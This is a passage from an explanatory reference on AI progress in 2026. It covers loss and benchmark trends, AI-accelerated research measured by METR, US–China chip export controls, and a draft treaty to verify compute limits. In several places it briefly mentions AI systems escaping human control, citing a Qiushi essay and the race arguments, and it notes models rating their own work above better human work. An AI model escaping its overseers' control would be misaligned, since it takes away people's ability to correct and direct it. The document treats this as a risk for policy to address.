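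Models can also differ greatly in usefulness at the same loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 on a test the company uses, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5. o3, a later model with roughly the same loss, gets 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, since the best score on Epoch AI's public version of the index rose by only 8.5 points between August 2025 and March 2026.

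Most of that gap came from a second stage of training and from letting the model reason before it answers. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it must answer a hard question immediately, it can do very little calculation, like a person who has to multiply two six-digit numbers without working through the steps. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation and use each step in the next one. An answer that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly a thousand times as much compute as a ten-token answer.

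Models reason badly at length unless they are trained to. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI described the first results in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, and o1, which was trained this way, solved 74 per cent. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83 per cent. With 1,000 tries at each problem and a scoring program to choose among them, it solved 93 per cent.

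So repeated attempts give steadily smaller returns, but they can still turn a rare success into a reliable one. If a model finds a correct proof once in 100 tries, 500 tries will produce at least one correct proof 99 per cent of the time. This works only if there is a way to recognise the correct proof. Generating 500 business plans is no more useful than generating one if the model can't identify the good ones. More tries also don't help if the chance of success on each try is zero, as for Vinge's dog.

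Epoch AI examined whether progress on four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models appeared. On three of them, progress became two to three times faster at about that time. It did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated on training models to work within such limits.

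*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) treats reasoning as a single boost to ordinary language models that made growth look exponential for a while. Its S-shaped curve also fits the data, though by the paper's own account the data cannot settle whether that curve or an exponential one is right. Benchmark results since its publication show no sign of levelling off.

### Better methods, and whether they need scale

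Developers get more capability from better methods as well as more compute, and they often multiply the two and call the product effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that methods become three times as efficient each year, using a single rate for all developers.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) an earlier estimate that methods had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, added published results for others, and could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Much of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in a small model to enormous in a large one.

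Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from newer training text and newer model-building recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe and a public collection of training text, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two hardly affected each other, so their gains multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

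Patel and Han used about a sixty-thousandth of the compute that trained Chinchilla, and they warn that the balance may differ in large models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers use far more compute without training breaking down, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot detect.

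These results weaken the argument that better methods will make superintelligence cheap even if compute stops growing. A method that pays off only at a large scale is of little use to someone with a few servers. In the earlier example of a ban on the largest training runs, a developer who wanted to get round it after ten years would need about 2,700 H100 chips at Patel and Han's rate, instead of 25. (Their experiment covers only pretraining and public methods, so the true number could be well below that.)

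### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same private sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Between those two losses, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

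Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A scaling law by itself predicts the opposite. If training compute grows fivefold every year, the corrected Chinchilla formula removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss each year, so each year's fall should be about a quarter smaller than the last. For the fall to become seven times as steep, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. A developer whose effective compute had been tripling each year would need it to grow at least 3⁷ times, or about 2,200 times, a year. Nobody bought chips at anything like that rate. OpenAI's graph gives dates but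 no compute figures, which Raschka regretted, so outsiders can't calculate what results they should have expected from the company's spending.

One explanation is that the loss fell unusually slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when almost all its progress came from later stages of training. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 similarly. This seems the most natural reading, and it implies that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

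The other explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research, in which case the rapid fall could continue. Pachocki thinks it might, perhaps with a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. Both explanations could be true, and another year of measurements should show how much each contributed.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Another worry is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. Differences in how companies split text also prevent comparisons between them. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to guess.

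Scores on capability indexes did not jump when the loss did. On 5 December METR tentatively suggested that this was because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model may improve at guessing the next token without improving equally at long answers (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not predict what reinforcement learning will add.

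### Broad but uneven ability

Language models have gained abilities in far more areas than any chess program did. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well a system copes with something new. The system gets small interactive puzzles without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve every puzzle, but the best models scored below 1 per cent. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard software.

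The hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on this part was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent in September.

A sceptic could answer that benchmark problems, unlike open problems, have known solutions, which may resemble something in the training data. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old open question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the answer is a counterexample and that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof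 checkers.

The same models do much worse at ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The agents received the original briefs and files, and people judged whether a client would accept the result as no worse than the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Progress was rapid, but the best model still failed on most of the projects.

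Epoch AI ran a similar test in November 2026 and described it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, even though they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the findings that mattered, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

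More compute improves a model's ability most where feedback is reliable and easy to get. A proof checker can immediately check whether a mathematical proof is correct, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts and let it make thousands more on a new problem. No existing program can recognise an insightful research report, and a model that rates its own draft above a better one can't do the checking either.

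This evidence supports most of the competition argument's premise about processing, because compute has given language models abilities across many subjects that nobody programmed. They might remain poor at judging what is worth doing, and so fall short of superintelligence as defined in this reference. The jump from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is a reason not to assume they will.

### AI that speeds up AI research

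The modern version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Faster systems could lead to better ones, because they would find better methods sooner and could use them to train the next model.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's follow-up in November estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training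 runs but only a quarter of the time at writing code for running models. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

Such figures measure activity, and OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind them because research has many possible bottlenecks. METR tried to measure progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models.

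METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the most detailed account, reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

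Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. A rival explanation, from the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), uses only public scores. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of reasoning a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

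If METR is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If the two had contributed equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
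2. Researchers need both labour and compute to find better methods, because they have to test their ideas. If both inputs matter equally and compute for experiments stays the same, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour.

Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold increase, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's employees, when asked, put it at about twelvefold.

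What happens next depends on whether more labour can keep making up for limited compute. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that it cannot. AI can help a team write code and prepare a test in hours instead of days, but the team still has to wait for chips to run the test. Kevin Kelly raised the same objection about fusion research.

The disagreement is about the second step of Cotra's calculation. Suppose that waiting for experiments took up 24 per cent of researchers' time before AI assistance, that AI speeds up all their other work, and that nothing shortens the wait. A tenfold increase in labour would then have the same effect as under Cotra's square-root rule, so today's data could not tell the two apart. Further increases would have very different effects:

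| Speed of research labour | Progress in methods, square-root rule | Progress in methods, fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 10× | 4.0× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 4.2× |

Under the square-root rule, the feedback could become explosive only if new ideas did not get harder to find too quickly. With a fixed waiting time, progress would level off at about four times the old rate, no matter how clever the AI researchers became.

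Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best available evidence against O'Shei, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they would choose them well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han quote, thinks automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data just by trying different data and measuring the results.

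However, the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments can mislead. If the most valuable methods show their advantage only at large scale, researchers have to test them at that scale. Those experiments use the most chips, and a tenfold increase in labour doesn't shorten a three-month training run.

METR's report persuaded several forecasters that the feedback will be strong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so they are estimating how fast companies could go if they chose to, without predicting whether they will.

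The dispute also affects how well a limit on chips would work. If compute for experiments fell to a tenth and AI labour stayed the same, progress in methods would fall to about a third under the square-root rule, or to about an eighth if waiting times grew in proportion. But AI labour also runs on chips, so a developer that lost nine tenths of its chips would have less AI labour as well as fewer experiments. If AI did nearly all the work, the developer's progress would fall to about a tenth even under the square-root rule.

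## The United States and China: chip controls and talks

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. China is also the rival most Americans have in mind when they say that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that people in the AI industry often argue that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson, an American journalist, noticed that many of the people who said this had just admitted they were not experts on China.

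### The American case for racing

The best-known version of the case is *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AI companies to automate their own research by about 2027 and to reach superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive in a war as the American advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also thought the companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal any lead they had, and he expected the US government to take over the work.

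In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission listed a Manhattan Project for AGI first among its recommendations. It wanted Congress to offer AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and to give the project priority for scarce supplies. The commission presented little evidence that China had a similar project.

Senior officials repeated the case in September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace. President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium, saying America would lose its edge over China. On 26 September Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", compared the fears about AI to hoaxes, and said America was "leading China by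 a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

A large lead is an odd reason for refusing to slow down, because a country far ahead can give up some of its lead and still be in front. Trump's refusal makes more sense if he thinks the danger is imaginary, since slowing down would then shrink the lead for no benefit. In the race models, a government with that belief is in a prisoner's dilemma.

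Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone further, saying that if America loses AI to China, it's all over. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe. Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma but doubts that superintelligence would let either disarm the other. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors share Katzke and Futerman's worry that such a project could be attacked, and think China might use a cyberattack.

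People also cite the race as a reason to oppose ordinary safety rules, but this argument is much weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules are too small a burden to affect the outcome. Suppose they added 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. If the cost of reaching a given result falls fourfold every year, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the developer would make up the difference in less than three days. If they added 10 per cent, it would take 25 days.

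### What China is trying to build

Thompson interviewed a dozen experts, and they disagreed. Sheehan says Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve many industries at once. China's main AI policy of recent years is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Americans interpret each new result as a sign of how close AGI is, but Sheehan thinks China's leaders do not.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies are more ambitious than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the leading ones, both say their goal is AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sounded committed to it in a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026. Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a long post about Chinese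 reactions. According to the post, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

Chinese and American researchers who both call their goal AGI may expect to reach it by different routes. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI growing slowly out of robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian points out that each vision suits its country's circumstances, since China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips.

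Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares America to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. In Rapley's account, Beijing worries about AI, and regulates it more than Washington does. But it sees runaway self-improvement as a problem for the Americans who are closest to causing it, and thinks they are free to stop if their own systems frighten them.

China's focus on putting AI into factories makes it less likely to slow down to match the United States, but it also weakens the case for racing, because a rival with that focus will not necessarily build superintelligence as soon as America pauses. The focus may not last, though. Chinese companies' plans have changed a good deal since 2024, and China can also use data centres built for its factories to train larger models.

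Some Chinese researchers also make the competition argument. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek and expects AI to match him at it within a year. Liu reasons that slacking off would not save his career, because other companies' models would end it anyway. He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. American scientists made the same argument about Germany in 1942, and some Americans now make it about China, so each side thinks it would be dangerous to stop.

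### The chip controls step by step

Under the first rules, a chip's score was the number of trillions of operations it could do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. The H100 scored about 15,800.

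| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted fast chips with fast links, and the tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the test for links, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too | Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Chinese chipmakers drew on memory they had stockpiled |
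| January 2025 | Announced limits on chip sales to most of the world | The Trump administration withdrew them in May |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20 | It reversed the decision in July, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip |
| December 2025 | Agreed to license the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue | Critics accused Trump of arming a rival |

Nvidia redesigned its chips after each of the first two rules. The H800, its response to the first, kept nearly all of the H100's processing speed for AI, so for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy most of the computing power the rule was meant to deny them. The H20, its response to the second, had only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed but read its memory slightly faster, which made it poor for training models but quite good for running them.

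The H200 scores about the same as the H100, more than three times the original limit. Selling it is hard to reconcile with the claim that whoever wins AI wins everything. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the decision, arguing that AI progress had levelled off and that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the largest chip market. The results of 2026 have made the first reason out of date, and the case for selling is now much weaker if it depends on superintelligence being far away.

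The United States then went back to tightening its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent computers in other countries. The controls on chipmaking tools have been harder to get around, because the Netherlands and Japan joined them and ASML has never sold China its extreme ultraviolet machines.

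### DeepSeek, Huawei and the size of the gap

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. It sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, but V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

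DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier experiments and staff. The run used about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China before October 2023. Many people still took the figure as proof that the controls had failed, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on one day in January 2025. But better methods make each chip more valuable, so a company that is good at saving compute still wants more of it. Liang had said a few months earlier that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

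Huawei makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C, which went into wide use in 2025, joins two dies and has about four fifths of an H100's processing speed. Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. It sold a system of 384 Ascend chips that was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's best 72-chip system and used nearly four times as much electricity. China has enough electricity for this but cannot yet make enough chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek told users that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, but running models on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for training.

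In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months, so a fourteenfold gap corresponds to about 27 months of growth.

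Chinese models are much closer than that. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap at 2.7 per cent. Qi also quotes JPMorgan's view that two Chinese models released that summer came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run. These comparisons use public models. American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so China probably lags further behind the best existing systems.

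### How a follower catches up

A follower with a fraction of the leader's compute can stay seven months behind because following is cheaper. If the cost of a given result falls fourfold a year, a company that reaches it seven months later pays less than half of what the leader paid, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

A follower usually learns a lot from the leader. A leader may have to try ten ideas to find one that works, and the follower can try that one first. OpenAI hid the details of how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1, four months later. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and hope to reuse American work on safety and security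 as well.

None of this helps China once nobody is ahead of it, so an American slowdown would slow China too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is roughly the present lag, so the estimate assumes that China would continue at its present speed after the United States stopped.

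A simple model shows how much this assumption matters. Measure progress in months of work at the leader's normal pace, and let the follower's speed be *a* + *bg*. Here *a* is the speed it could manage alone, *g* is the gap, and *b* sets how much it gains from copying. If the gap has been steady at seven months, the follower must have been moving as fast as the leader, so *a* + 7*b* = 1. If the leader then stops, the follower catches up after

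7 × ln(1/*a*) / (1 − *a*) months.

From then on it moves at speed *a*. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach the level the leader would have reached in two years without the pause.

| Follower's speed alone, *a* | Time to catch up if the leader stops | Gap if the leader halves its speed | Time to reach the leader's two-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | Follower overtakes after 14 months | 2.6 years |
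| 50% | 10 months | Shrinks towards zero | 4.8 years |
| 25% | 13 months | Settles at 2.3 months | 9 years |
| 10% | 18 months | Settles at 3.1 months | 21 years |

A unilateral American pause could delay superintelligence by between seven months and many years, depending on how fast a follower could advance on its own, which nobody has measured. A follower that could advance at only a quarter of the leader's full speed on its own would never overtake a leader that slowed to half speed.

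The true value of *a* is unlikely to be very low. DeepSeek has invented methods that American companies copied, and a Chinese company that took the lead would attract more money and talent. AI systems that do research would also raise *a*, because a company can use them without having a foreign leader to imitate. But a shortage of chips lowers *a* directly, since original research takes more experiments than copying. The export controls may therefore matter more during an American pause than they do now.

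The premise that a country abstaining from advanced AI can't stop the others is therefore only partly true of the United States. With its allies, it can slow China, the country most likely to overtake it, but not forever, because Huawei improves its chips every year and the controls give China a strong reason to fund those improvements.

### The presidents' talks in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that their three-day September summit in Washington produced no major breakthrough. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI-related accidents and misunderstandings, and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The agreement does not limit what either country may build. On the day both sides announced it, Trump said he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology, because "when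 you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry would go no further than "respects", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). (The new name has nothing to do with how capable the systems are.)

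They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

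China's official record of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") from the state news agency Xinhua (杨 and 王, 2026), is less detailed and has one sentence on the dangers of AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The record presents this as Xi's opinion, not as an agreement, and doesn't mention guardrails. According to the record, Trump listed "super intelligence", after farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The presidents may have gone further in private, but neither has publicly committed to anything that an inspector could check.

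Four days before Trump's announcement, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs reports that some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. But a trust dilemma requires both sides to see an uncontrolled superintelligence as a catastrophe for themselves, and the party's journal has now described it that way.

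Chinese commentators are much more suspicious when Americans say the same thing. In Qi's article, experts describe both the calls for a slowdown and the refusals to slow down as ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says American companies became nervous as Chinese models improved and now "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering" when asked about the slowdown.

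The suspicion has a basis. Dario Amodei's letter in favour of slowing down also asked for stricter chip controls and action against distillation. Seen from Beijing, it combined a proposal to slow down together with a proposal to hold China back. Amodei combined them because American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. That makes sense from an American point of view, but from a Chinese one it confirms that the purpose is to stay ahead. An American sceptic can answer Ma that a country that is behind also has something to gain from rules that bind the leader. Chip controls thus make a unilateral slowdown safer for the United States but an agreement harder to reach.

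Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du propose more limited cooperation in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They argue that the two countries can work together to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents without trusting each other, sharing models or slowing down. Both would suffer if an incident spread through shared software. Such cooperation would not delay superintelligence, but it could give each government first-hand evidence of how systems escape control.

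### What a verified limit would need

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have written a complete draft of an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it, and each would be free to check the other independently. Its main limits are on compute:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
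- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Training DeepSeek V3 took more than three times as much compute as the upper limit allows, so the agreement would forbid training a similar model, although people could keep using existing ones.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would take a month and use about 1.4 megawatts of electricity, no more than a large hospital. A satellite could easily miss a building like that, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were rather than rely on spotting data centres.

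New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. To find old ones, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 99 per cent, 200,000 would still be missing. A hidden site with 10,000 of those could complete a forbidden training run in three days.

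Inspectors must then tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. The draft gives them continuous physical access at first, in the hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later replace some of it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the hardware should report how much computation it does, both to its owner and to an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Such reports could reveal much less than a visit, which would reduce the risk of inspectors learning commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of leaks in their plan.

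The hardest objection is that better methods weaken any fixed limit. If methods improve threefold every year, after three years the sixteen unmonitored chips could do in ten weeks what would take them five years now. Aguirre's agency could lower the limit as methods improve, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

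This part of the plan most resembles what Kurzweil feared. Scher and colleagues dislike it too, but reply that superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That reply will satisfy only those who already expect superintelligence. A milder version would limit compute but not research. After three years of progress at the slower rate that Patel and Han measured, the sixteen chips would still need about nine months, so such a limit would work for a while and then fail.

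An agreement between only the United States and China would also not be enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* objects that any treaty against superintelligence must eventually bind everyone on Earth. Scher and colleagues agree, and expect the next country to catch up a couple of years after the two countries stopped. They propose offering other states security and access to AI, and threatening sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupting any project that continued. While the chip supply chain stays concentrated, the United States, China and their partners could also refuse to supply chips.

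The draft lets existing chips keep running approved models, so a state that withdrew could start a large training run within days. It might need a decade if it first had to rebuild its chip factories. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

They also wrote it for the AI of 2025. They warned that limits on training will not be enough once a model can do much of the work of AI research, because people could use that model to find methods that need less compute. Governments would then also have to control how people run existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections. OpenAI's agents already do some of the work of AI research, so an agreement signed now would need some controls on running models from the start.

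## AI companies' attempts to slow down

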